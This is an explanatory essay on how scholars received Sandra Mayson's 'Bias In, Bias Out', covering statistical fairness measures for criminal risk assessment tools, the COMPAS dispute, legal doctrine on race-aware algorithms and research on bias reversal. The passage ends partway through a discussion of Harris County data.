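# The reception of Sandra Mayson's "Bias In, Bias Out" in debates on algorithmic fairness

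## What does "Bias In, Bias Out" argue, and how does it differ from "Big Data's Disparate Impact"?

*Bias In, Bias Out*, by the law professor Sandra Mayson, is a 2019 Yale Law Journal article about crime prediction. Courts across the United States were then adopting risk assessment tools, which are checklists or statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss court. Judges use the scores in decisions about bail and sentencing, and critics had objected that the tools classify black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. Mayson agreed that the predictions were racially unequal. She argued that the cause was prediction itself, which projects past inequality into the future, and concluded that neither adjusting the tools nor banning them would remove the inequality. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) had asked a related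 question about software that screens job applicants, and Mayson drew on their answer.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool owned by Northpointe. The reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk (the false-positive rate). Among those who were, it had labelled 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk (the false-negative rate). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

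Northpointe replied that ProPublica's own data showed the opposite. Among defendants labeled high-risk, police had rearrested about 60% of both black and white defendants. On a separate scale for violent crime, the figure was about 20% for both groups. So a high-risk label indicated about the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants, a property statisticians call predictive parity.

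Mayson points out that both sides had their numbers right but were using different measures of equality. She uses a drawing of two groups of ten people, one gray and one black, to show why the measures give different results. The gray group has the higher base rate, meaning the share of a group to whom the predicted event happens. Police will rearrest three of the ten gray figures and two of the ten black ones. The tool labels four gray figures and two black figures high risk.

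| | Gray group | Black group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Labelled high risk | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| High-risk labels that prove right | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| False-negative rate | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Half the high-risk labels are correct in each group, so the groups are equal by the measure Northpointe cared about. But among figures who will stay out of trouble, a gray one is more than twice as likely as a black one to be labeled high-risk, and ProPublica cared about that disparity.

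Could a better designer have avoided this? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that settles the matter. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then, in any group,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

For the gray group, the false-positive rate is 3/7 × 1 × 2/3, or 2/7. For the black group, it is 2/8 × 1 × 1/2, or 1/8. If the designer keeps PPV at one half in both groups and also equalises the false-negative rates, only p/(1−p) still differs between the groups, so the gray false-positive rate must be about 1.7 times the black one. When base rates are unequal, PPV, false-negative rates and false-positive rates cannot all be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect.

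Changing the cutoff for a high-risk label reduces one disparity but creates another. If the tool labels one more black figure high risk, and that person is not rearrested, the black false-positive rate rises to 2/8, close to the gray group's 2/7. But now only one in three black figures labelled high risk is rearrested. The designer can lower the gray group's rate to one in three as well, by labelling three gray figures high risk, only one of whom is rearrested. The tool then misses two of the three gray figures who are rearrested and one of the two black figures who are.

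The equation also fits the Broward County data. Chouldechova used ProPublica's records on 6,150 black and white defendants and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, as measured in the data. With those base rates and ProPublica's error rates, the equation gives the share of high-risk labels that were correct as about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, close to the 60% that Northpointe reported. The gap ProPublica found is therefore about what we would expect from any tool with predictive parity and that level of accuracy when applied to these two groups, so the gap alone is not evidence that the COMPAS formula is biased. The calculation doesn't explain why the base rates differed or settle whether a new arrest was the right thing to predict.

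Two of the other measures of equality Mayson lists matter for the later debate. Statistical parity requires that a tool label the same share of each group high risk. The tool in the drawing fails this test because it labels 40% of one group high risk and 20% of the other. A single-threshold rule requires that people with the same estimated risk get the same label, whatever their race. Mayson also admits that "false positive" is a loose term here, since most tools only estimate a probability. If a person with a 60% chance of rearrest is not rearrested, that does not prove the estimate wrong. She keeps the term because it shows who bears the burden of uncertainty.

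### Prediction as a mirror

Chouldechova's equation takes the base rates as given, while Mayson's central claim concerns where they come from and how prediction uses them. She argues that prediction assumes the future will repeat the past unless someone intervenes. A model identifies the traits associated with arrest in old records and checks new defendants for them. In her words, it "holds a mirror to the past". If the records show more frequent arrests of black people, a competent model will predict arrest more often for black people.

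Mayson's title adapts the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out", which refers to bad data. The title can mislead, because her argument also covers accurate data. An accurate record of an unequal society produces unequal forecasts just as surely as a skewed one does.

The argument also applies to human prediction. A judge at a bail hearing reasons from past cases too, but from fewer of them and less visibly. Mayson calls the algorithm's reflection precise and the judge's cloudy, and she sees "every reason to expect" that human prediction is equally unequal. This claim has weaker support than the rest of her argument. A theorem shows that unequal base rates force some inequality in the results, whether a judge or a machine makes the yes-or-no forecasts. But no theorem determines how large the inequality is or who bears it, because both depend on how judges actually decide.

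Because predictions reflect the data behind them, Mayson puts most weight on the target variable, the event a model is built to predict. Tools that claim to predict crime generally predict arrest, since nobody has a record of who committed which crimes. Police records are a poor substitute. In FBI data for 2017, police cleared 45.6% of reported violent offences and 17.6% of reported property offences by arrest, and victims never report most crimes. Arrest rates also differ sharply by race. Mayson calculated from the same year's figures that the black arrest rate was at least double the white rate in every category except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

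### Distortion and differential offending

Gaps like these have two possible explanations, and Mayson complains that people in the debate tend to assume one or the other without saying so.

One is distortion, where the racial gap in the data does not match any gap in the event of concern. Mayson's standard example is marijuana. Black and white Americans use it at about equal rates, but police have arrested black people for it far more often. Where that happens, a model trained on arrests overstates the danger that black defendants pose. A given score may accurately estimate the chance of arrest and still correspond to a lower chance of crime for a black defendant than for a white one.

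The other explanation is differential offending, a real difference between groups in how often they commit a given crime. Mayson discusses it carefully because the association of blackness with crime is one of the oldest themes in racist thought. She notes that white and Hispanic college students use illicit drugs more than black and Asian students do, that white men commit most high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance, and that firearm homicide rates have been higher in black communities than in white ones. She attributes such differences to social and economic conditions, above all segregation and the denial of resources, and rejects the idea that any group is innately prone to crime. In Broward County, arrest rates for violent offences were higher among black defendants. The researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp had argued that such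 gaps reflect real differences in offending. Mayson takes no position, saying she has neither the data nor the expertise to judge.

The distinction matters because each cause calls for a different remedy. The remedy for distortion is a target variable closer to the harm the state wants to prevent. If no fair data on that harm exist, officials should stop predicting it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission came close to this conclusion when it decided it could not forecast violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. If the data are sound and offending really does differ, no change to the model will help, so Mayson would have the state respond to the forecast with support by default instead of detention.

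Mayson concedes that it may sometimes be impossible to tell which case applies. Even arrests for violent crime could be skewed, for example if white communities report domestic violence less often. She argues that if a risk cannot be measured without racial distortion, it cannot justify coercion by the state. Although the article defends algorithms in principle, applying this rule consistently would exclude most tools of the time. They estimated the chance of arrest for any offence, which Mayson says is not an acceptable thing to predict.

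The same reasoning leads her to reject the three reforms that critics most often proposed. Excluding race and the factors that track it fails, she argues, because whatever predicts an event that occurs at different rates across races will tend to correlate with race too, so removing the disparity removes the predictive power. She calls equalising high-risk labels or error rates across races algorithmic affirmative action, and she thinks it produces a model that matches neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. Abandoning algorithms would return the predictions to officials who rely on the same unequal past.

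### What Barocas and Selbst had argued

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former engineer, asked what happens when employers use data mining to choose whom to hire. Data mining software searches old records for statistical patterns and turns them into rules. James Grimmelmann, who reviewed a 2014 draft for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, described it as an attempt to map employment discrimination doctrine onto data mining. He thought the pairing made sense because both fields look for overall patterns in many individual acts.

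Barocas and Selbst describe how such software can discriminate, mostly without anyone intending it. The choice of target variable can cause this. Databases don't record who is a "good employee", so the employer must pick something measurable, such as how long people stay in the job. If turnover is higher in one group for reasons unrelated to ability, a model that predicts tenure will screen that group out.

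The training examples are another source of bias. St George's Hospital in London trained a program on its earlier admissions decisions to sort medical school applicants. Staff had marked down equally qualified women and ethnic minorities, and the program learned to do the same. Records can also leave people out. A Boston app that detected potholes through drivers' smartphones would collect less data from neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones.

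The choice of what details to record about each person can also disadvantage some groups. An employer that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university may overlook able people from groups that seldom attend famous ones, even though a finer measure of skill would have identified them. Even a full and accurate set of details can act as a proxy for group membership. Traits that predict performance may also correlate with race or sex, so the model sorts people by group even when its data doesn't include either.

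In the last mechanism, which Barocas and Selbst call masking, an employer who wants to discriminate skews the data or the model on purpose and uses the software to hide the intent.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. It covers masking, if the plaintiff can prove it, but not a model that absorbed its bias from old records. A plaintiff challenging such a model must claim disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that fall harder on a protected group. The employer can often defend the practice as a business necessity by showing that it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find predictors, so a model that reproduces past discrimination may satisfy this defence because it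 predicts well. In a statement for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, Barocas and Selbst said their article explains why data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally and how Title VII would treat such cases.

Barocas and Selbst are pessimistic about correcting biased models. When past discrimination produced the records, there is often no obvious way to correct them, and adjusting a model's results by race afterwards raises a conflict within discrimination law. The anticlassification view holds that the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race, whatever the purpose, while the antisubordination view holds that it should reform practices that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower position, even if that means taking race into account. A fix that satisfies one view may violate the other. Barocas and Selbst end by calling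 for "a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean.

### Where the two articles part

The most obvious difference is the field. Barocas and Selbst write about private employers and ask whether a rejected applicant could win in court, while Mayson writes about police, prosecutors and judges and sets legal liability aside.

The two papers also place the source of the problem differently, though the difference is smaller than their titles suggest. Most of the mechanisms in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* are points in the building of a model where somebody made a choice or a record went wrong, and several of them would count as distortion in Mayson's terms. Proxies are the exception, because the data behind them may be accurate and the inequality real, which is very close to her case of differential offending. Mayson makes that case central and extends it to every kind of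 prediction, including a judge's hunch. This lets her argue, as Barocas and Selbst did not need to, that if the problem is in prediction itself, returning to human judgment does not avoid it.

The two papers propose different remedies because they address different settings. An employer with one vacancy must turn somebody away, so Barocas and Selbst look to the model and the law that governs it. A court doesn't have a fixed number of releases to give out. It can respond to a high-risk defendant with something other than detention, so Mayson can leave the forecast unequal and change its consequences.

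Mayson draws on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's "Big Data's Disparate Impact" and thanks both men for comments. Her footnotes cite the article among the works that showed machines can discriminate, and again as one of a handful that connected computer science with legal scholarship. She borrows its term "masking" but reports no evidence that masking is a serious concern in current criminal justice tools, and adds that publishing the data would let outsiders check. She also credits Barocas and Selbst with the point that algorithms expose the conflict between anticlassification and antisubordination. The same conflict appears in her own list of fairness measures, where a ban on race as an input fits anticlassification and equal results fit antisubordination.

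Mayson draws most importantly on "Big Data's Disparate Impact" when she responds to the objection that crime data can never be known to be free of racial skew. She cites Barocas and Selbst's warning that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will learn the prejudice, and cites them again for the possibility that past-crime data are too poor to support any prediction. Mayson accepts this problem, which Barocas and Selbst had raised about software, and argues that it applies to human forecasters as well.

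Mayson posted a draft on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, in October 2018, so other scholars could respond before the journal printed it. By June 2026 the SSRN copy had 2,455 downloads and 15,714 abstract views. These figures don't include citations or readers of the journal's copy.

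## How did legal scholars and philosophers answer its case against equalising error rates?

Mayson has two objections to making a risk assessment tool err equally often across races. The practical one is that the adjustment makes the tool less accurate, and that the extra mistakes may fall mostly on black communities. The conceptual one goes further, because it would hold even if the adjustment didn't reduce accuracy.

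### The incoherence argument

She begins by arguing that any demand for equal treatment depends on a judgment about who is alike. An employer who treats two equally skilled and experienced applicants differently owes an explanation, but a shared love of mint chocolate chip ice cream creates no such obligation. Skill is a proper ground for hiring and taste in ice cream isn't, so deciding who is alike means deciding what the proper grounds are.

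She thinks the term "risk score" already implies the basis for comparing people. Such a score states a statistical risk, so two people who pose the same statistical risk are alike and should get the same score. She regards this single-threshold rule as part of the concept of risk assessment.

Equalising false-positive rates means comparing black and white defendants who will not go on to commit a crime, and equalising false-negative rates means comparing those who will. Nobody can identify either group at the bail hearing, and if chance plays any part in people's lives, nobody could do so even in principle. Mayson therefore argues that demanding equal error rates amounts to saying that outcomes are the right basis for predicting outcomes, which she calls "deeply incoherent".

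In Mayson's example, base rates differ by race, and a designer equalises the error rates by labelling white defendants high risk from a 15% chance of rearrest and black defendants from 25%. A white defendant with a 20% chance is then labelled high risk, but a black defendant with the same chance is not. She accepts that engineers can build such a tool, but objects that its labels no longer correspond to risk, and calls the result "race-specific risk sorting". She thinks statistical parity fails for a similar reason, since it treats whole racial groups as alike whatever the statistical differences between them. Some readers may welcome the damage to crime prediction, but she replies that they should argue openly for abandoning it instead of using an equality rule to undermine it.

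The example works, but "incoherent" is too strong. A rule about average results doesn't require anyone to know an individual's outcome in advance. It is coherent to want courts to convict few innocent people even though jurors don't know who is innocent. Doctors likewise judge a screening test partly by the share of sick people it catches, which groups patients by the fact the test is supposed to discover. Mayson does show that when base rates differ, equal error rates will usually require different labels for people with the same estimated risk, but someone could understand this and still prefer equal error rates.

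### Belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman separates what we ought to believe from what we ought to do. In one of her examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat in the house has given a baby rabies, but recommends treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be.

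Predictive parity lets a judge trust a score equally without knowing the defendant's race. Hellman thinks it is poorly suited to measuring fairness, because it concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns how people are treated. She looks instead at the balance between the two kinds of error. Criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting one innocent person, while airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. A state that struck the first balance for white defendants and the second for black defendants would be applying different rules by race. She therefore asks whether the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate is the same for each group, a condition she calls error ratio parity.

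Hellman's measure, the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate, can be equal in two groups whose false-positive rates differ. Suppose a tool has a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 20% in one group, and 20% and 10% in another. The ratio is 2 in both groups, although harmless people in the first group are twice as likely to get a high-risk label. ProPublica's COMPAS figures show a disparity on both measures, with a ratio of about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Mayson lists a similar ratio, based on the number of errors instead of their rates, but leaves it out of her definition of algorithmic affirmative action.

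Hellman concedes that unequal error ratios don't prove unequal treatment. A court that applies one standard to everybody will still make a different mix of errors among the first hundred people police meet and arrest than among a hundred people arrested on strong evidence. But she argues that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect either that the data are distorted or that the data are accurate and the tool compounds an earlier injustice. If black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, then a tool that uses schooling makes past unfairness a reason for worse treatment now.

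Mayson's incoherence argument doesn't apply to this position. An auditor who calculates error rates after two years of follow-up already knows the outcomes, so nobody has to base a prediction on them. Mayson herself recommends auditing tools for racial disparity "by any equality metric" and then looking for the cause. She and defenders of this position disagree about what a designer should build but agree that error rates are useful evidence.

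Hellman also never takes up the incoherence argument by name. One of her footnotes cites *Bias In, Bias Out* for the point that existing inequalities in crime and arrests will produce unequal predictions. Four more concern Mayson's proposal to respond to risk with support. Hellman calls the article "insightful" and agrees that false positives matter less if a high-risk label brings help. Her practical reservations are that the proposal is demanding and that lenders and employers would need different remedies. Other footnotes cite Mayson's earlier article *Dangerous Defendants* on predicting arrests for serious violent crime only.

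Hellman also influenced Mayson, who had read Hellman's article before publication and credits her with the distinction between algorithms used to decide what to believe and those used to decide what to do. Mayson puts risk assessment tools in the first group, which lets her judge them by their accuracy and leave fairness to whoever acts on the score.

### Who bears the burden

Aziz Huq, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), had proposed a different test: as Mayson reports it, predictive programs should try to avoid imposing any net burden on communities of color. Much violent crime happens between people of the same race, so detaining a dangerous black defendant may protect black neighbours. Huq counts everyone the policy affects, so he would weigh that benefit against the harm to black defendants who were never going to hurt anyone.

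Hellman objects that a benefit to one person doesn't remove unfairness to another. She imagines an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C. Badly prepared men who never sat the exam gain, because they now face less competition for jobs. Few people would say this makes the exam fair to the men who took it. Her example is persuasive about the individual's complaint, but it doesn't answer Huq's question, because a legislature deciding whether to adopt a tool has to ask how it will affect a whole community. Mayson also considers the total burden on black communities in her practical objection to equal error rates, so she is closer to Huq than to Hellman on this point.

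Mayson answers that she and Huq are discussing different things. He starts from the premise that these tools are "mechanisms to allocate coercion", whereas she asks how to measure risk. Their proposals are therefore "not necessarily inconsistent".

That separation holds only partly when the score leads straight to detention. If a law required judges to detain everyone labelled high risk, an estimated 20% chance of rearrest would still be a measurement, and it should be the same for a black and a white defendant who pose the same risk. But the label would also be a decision, because whoever set the cutoff would have decided who goes to jail. Mayson allows that the choice of equality measure "might look different" for algorithms that hand out a benefit or burden directly. Under such a law, that concession would apply to the cutoff.

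In fact, the cutoff involves a value judgment even without such a law. Mayson says that a given degree of risk "cannot coherently be both" high and low. But a 20% chance of rain can be high enough to move a wedding indoors and too low to cancel a walk. The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a formula for the best cutoff when a decision-maker wants to minimise expected harm. If correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to

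$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where C_FP is the harm of detaining someone needlessly and C_FN is the harm of releasing someone who is then rearrested. A 15% cutoff makes sense if a needless detention is about 0.18 times as bad as a missed rearrest, and a 25% cutoff if it is about 0.33 times as bad. So Mayson's two cutoffs would both be right if needless detention did nearly twice as much harm to black defendants as to white ones, relative to a missed rearrest. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is systematically worse for black defendants and their communities, and that this might justify different cutoffs. Nobody in this exchange measures the difference, so the factor of two is only an illustration. It does show that different cutoffs can follow from a coherent view about harm.

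### Are unequal error rates unfair at all?

Even so, Long mostly agrees with Mayson. He also calls equal false-positive rates an "incoherent standard", though he is criticising the measure rather than her article. He argues that equalising them requires different cutoffs whenever base rates differ, whether or not errors do more harm in one group.

Long imagines a teacher grading two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in Section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of 10 (40%) in Section 2. One of those four, Filbert, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that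 Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to Section 2, because the teacher graded both sections in the same way.

That reply depends on why the error rates differ, which the example leaves unstated. If one teacher applies one standard and still gets 40% of the A papers wrong in Section 2, against 10% in Section 1, the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers. That may be chance with term papers, but with defendants we would want to know why black defendants who would not reoffend have records that look more like those of people who do. If the reason is that police arrest them more often for trivial things, the complaint is a good one, although it should be directed at the data.

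In another of Long's cases, which closely fits Mayson's proposals, the state gives cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Equal false-positive rates would require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Mayson likewise says that extra false positives become "an asset" once a high-risk label brings support.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires almost none of the usual statistical measures. He quotes Mayson's statement that "Race neutrality is not attainable" as one of several pessimistic readings of the impossibility theorems. In his counterexample, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to Room A or Room B. An algorithm ignores the rooms, reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. No other method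 could be expected to predict as well.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predictions that prove right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False-positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False-negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 3 | 1 |

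Nobody has treated anyone unfairly because of their room, yet both error rates and Hellman's ratio differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. They differ because Room A has more clear-cut coins. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, only calibration within groups survives, since 75% of the people with a 75% score get heads, whichever room they are in.

The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It doesn't refute Hellman's claim that they are grounds for suspicion, and Hedden says that they may be evidence of unfairness. It also doesn't refute Mayson's claim about neutrality, because she and Hedden mean different things by the word. She means that no tool can remove every racial disparity when base rates differ, which is compatible with his view that a tool need not wrong anyone because of their group.

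Hedden's example does conflict with one of Mayson's own standards. She wants tools to follow a single-threshold rule, to have predictive parity as far as that rule allows, and to rank people equally accurately in each racial group. Ranking accuracy is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't, counting ties as half. In Hedden's example, it is 80% in Room A and 60% in Room B. A fair and optimal algorithm can therefore fail her third standard, which is better understood as a check on how useful a tool is for each group.

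Hedden stresses that his rooms are unlike races. Room membership is random, carries no history of oppression and has no effect on the coins. Race affects both how people behave and what their records contain, so people will disagree about which facts a fair tool should use, and the coin example can't settle that disagreement.

### Race as an input

Hedden touches on this problem in a variation where the coins have no labels. We know only that everyone in Room A has a 10% coin and everyone in Room B has a 30% coin. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on which room each person is in, and he is inclined to allow this.

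Mayson reaches a similar view from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there constantly arrested black men for trivial things but hardly ever arrested white men, so three past arrests suggested that a white man was unusually risky, but only that a black man had been living in the city. A colorblind tool gives both men the same score, which overstates the black man's risk relative to the white man's. A tool that takes account of race can learn to give the black man's arrests less weight. This is compatible with the single-threshold rule because it changes the risk estimate but not the cutoff.

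She has some evidence beyond the anecdote. Several developers of risk tools found that past misdemeanor convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of color than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its model because their meaning varied so much by race, even though this made the model less accurate. But using race helps most when the model predicts something that policing habits affect less. If the model predicts any arrest, a man whom police have often stopped for trivial things may well face another trivial arrest, and a high score for him could be accurate.

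In the United States, a government that classifies people by race usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to show a compelling interest and a close fit between that interest and the use of race. Hellman says race-specific cutoffs would trigger this test and probably fail it. A state that adopted Mayson's 15% and 25% cutoffs would therefore probably lose in court, whatever philosophers concluded about coherence.

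Hellman thinks that using race to decide how much weight other facts deserve may be different, and she relies on two kinds of case. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal trial court let the census ask about race without applying strict scrutiny, because collecting information differs from acting on it. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), an appeals court allowed police to search for a black suspect because a victim had described one. The police were relying on a generalisation about witnesses, not about black people. Hellman argues that using race only to weight housing or arrest records is similar, because it affects people indirectly and the generalisation is about what the record means. The second comparison is open to attack, because "arrests predict less when the defendant is black" sounds much more like a generalisation about black people than "witnesses are usually right" does.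 She also warns that the Supreme Court had not ruled on either kind of case.

Scholars also disagree about whether the law allows designers to change a model after seeing its racial effects. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because very few minority candidates had qualified. Barocas and Selbst read the decision as a barrier to revising a hiring model once it is in use. The law professor Pauline Kim, whom Mayson cites for the view that banning data on race can backfire, reads it more narrowly. Hellman sides with Kim, arguing that New Haven took something away from identifiable people who had studied for the exam, whereas a designer who revises a model for future cases does not.

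Three later works bear on the New Orleans remedy but are not replies to Mayson. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned that courts might treat race-aware corrections as affirmative action. They looked for a stronger legal basis in government contracting cases, which allow racial remedies tied to measured past discrimination. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang pointed out that most technical corrections use race or a proxy for it, while decisions that ignore race are preferred in law. She suggested using causal analysis to reconcile the two. Kim replied to the affirmative action framing in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that many such corrections simply remove unfairness from a model and need no special justification.

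The Supreme Court then made the affirmative action route much narrower in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). It struck down race-conscious university admissions and said that race may not operate as a stereotype. It still allowed remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, which is close to the basis Ho and Xiang had chosen. The case did not concern prediction, so it doesn't decide whether a tool may discount a black defendant's arrests.

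Federal policy also changed in 2025. Executive Order 14281, signed in April, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In December the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for recipients of federal money, which include many police departments and courts. These changes weaken the legal pressure to correct a racially unequal tool, but they don't alter the constitutional test for using race in one. As of 2026, race-specific cutoffs are still very hard to defend. The legality of race-specific weights is unsettled, and a cautious state agency has little reason to test it.

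## What did researchers find when they tested its claims on data?

Mayson's title reads like a general rule that software trained on data from biased people will share their bias. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth examined that rule in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2020) and found a common situation in which the opposite happens. They cite Mayson's article, along with Barocas and Selbst's, for the slogan.

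### How biased searches can make a model more lenient

The main example is police searches. Officers learn whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if they search them, so the records contain outcomes only for the people they chose to search. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem because they find out whether someone repays a loan only if they grant it.

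In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer searches a pedestrian when

$$E[Y \mid X,U,R] \ge c - \tau R$$

Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. X is the recorded details, such as age, place and time, and U is what the officer sees but doesn't record, such as the person's behavior. R is 1 for a black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. The left side is the chance of contraband, given everything the officer knows. On the right, c is the cost of a search, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and τ is the officer's bias, expressed as an extra payoff for searching a black person. An unbiased officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c. A biased officer lowers that threshold to c − τ for black people.

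To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that black pedestrians with identical recorded details fall into four equal groups whose members carry contraband with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Officers can tell the groups apart by behaviour, but a data scientist can't, because nobody recorded the behaviour. The cost c is 0.5.

| Threshold for black pedestrians | Share searched | Share of those searched who carry contraband | Share of everyone searched and found with contraband |
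|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no bias) | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

If the data scientist trains a model to predict contraband among the people searched, its estimate for these pedestrians falls from 60% to 40% as the officers become more biased. Each drop in the threshold adds people who are less likely to be carrying contraband than those already searched, which lowers the average. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If white pedestrians fall into the same four groups and always face the 0.5 threshold, the model estimates their risk at 60%, although the true average is 40% for both races. If its earlier officers had been biased enough, a police force that used the model to search anyone above 50% would search these white pedestrians but not the black ones.

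Whether a model inherits the officers' bias depends on its target variable. A model trained to predict the search itself gives higher scores to black people as bias grows, because officers search more of them. The same happens if the model predicts whether someone is both searched and found with contraband, a target that treats everyone the officers didn't search as carrying nothing.

This helps sort out Barocas and Selbst's examples. The program at St George's Hospital was trained to copy staff decisions, so it reproduced the staff's prejudice. An employer who predicts job performance from past hires' records could get the opposite bias. If a biased manager hires black applicants only when they are exceptional in ways the records omit, the model will overrate other black applicants with similar records.

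Rambachan and Roth's reversal result requires officers to use unrecorded information, and their model treats bias as a lower threshold. They note that stereotypes, or noisier judgments about one group, might lead to different results. Removing race from the model's inputs makes the outcome harder to predict, unless the other inputs fully reveal race.

They illustrated the results with records of over 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They limited the data to searches of black and non-Hispanic white people, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as information a later analyst would lack. They used one part of the data to fit a model of who carried contraband. In the rest, they dropped the searches that the model rated least likely to find contraband, using different cutoffs by race to simulate officers with varying degrees of bias.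 Each simulation kept half the searches, of which 80% to 95% involved black people. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on contraband placed fewer black people in the top half of predicted risk, while models trained on the search, or on search and contraband together, placed more there.

The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic records, but since the researchers created the bias themselves, it doesn't show that the bias of New York's actual officers had reversed. The number of searches was also fixed, so a lower cutoff for black people required a higher one for white people, which raised the predictions for white people and made the shift look larger.

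### Does bias reversal undermine Mayson's argument?

Rambachan and Roth show that the slogan does not always hold, but this weakens Mayson's argument much less. They assume that the records correctly show whether a searched person had contraband, whereas her main worry about crime data is that arrests are a skewed measure of crime, so the recorded outcome is itself wrong. And when the data are accurate and offending really differs between groups, her argument doesn't depend on a biased decision-maker.

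Rambachan and Roth don't apply their theorems to rearrest, but it closely resembles the combined outcome, which requires both contraband and a search. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a person is rearrested only if they commit an offence and the police catch them. A tool trained on rearrest therefore counts people who offended but weren't caught as people who didn't reoffend. By the economists' reasoning, we should expect the tool to inherit police bias.

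Bail adds an effect in the other direction, because courts can observe new offences only by defendants whom judges release. If judges are harsher on black defendants and release only those who seem exceptionally safe, a model trained on released defendants will understate the risk of black defendants in general. A bail tool could therefore reproduce police bias while reversing judges' bias, and the theorems don't determine which effect is larger.

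### How much does unequal policing distort the scores?

The police side of this is difficult to measure because police records don't contain the crimes police never found out about. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated those crimes from national surveys. They cite Mayson only in passing, among works on bias, so although their study bears on her claim about distortion, it wasn't designed to test it.

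Researchers sampled 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012, and calculated each person's score on four risk assessment tools. They first compared black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, and found that black people scored slightly higher.

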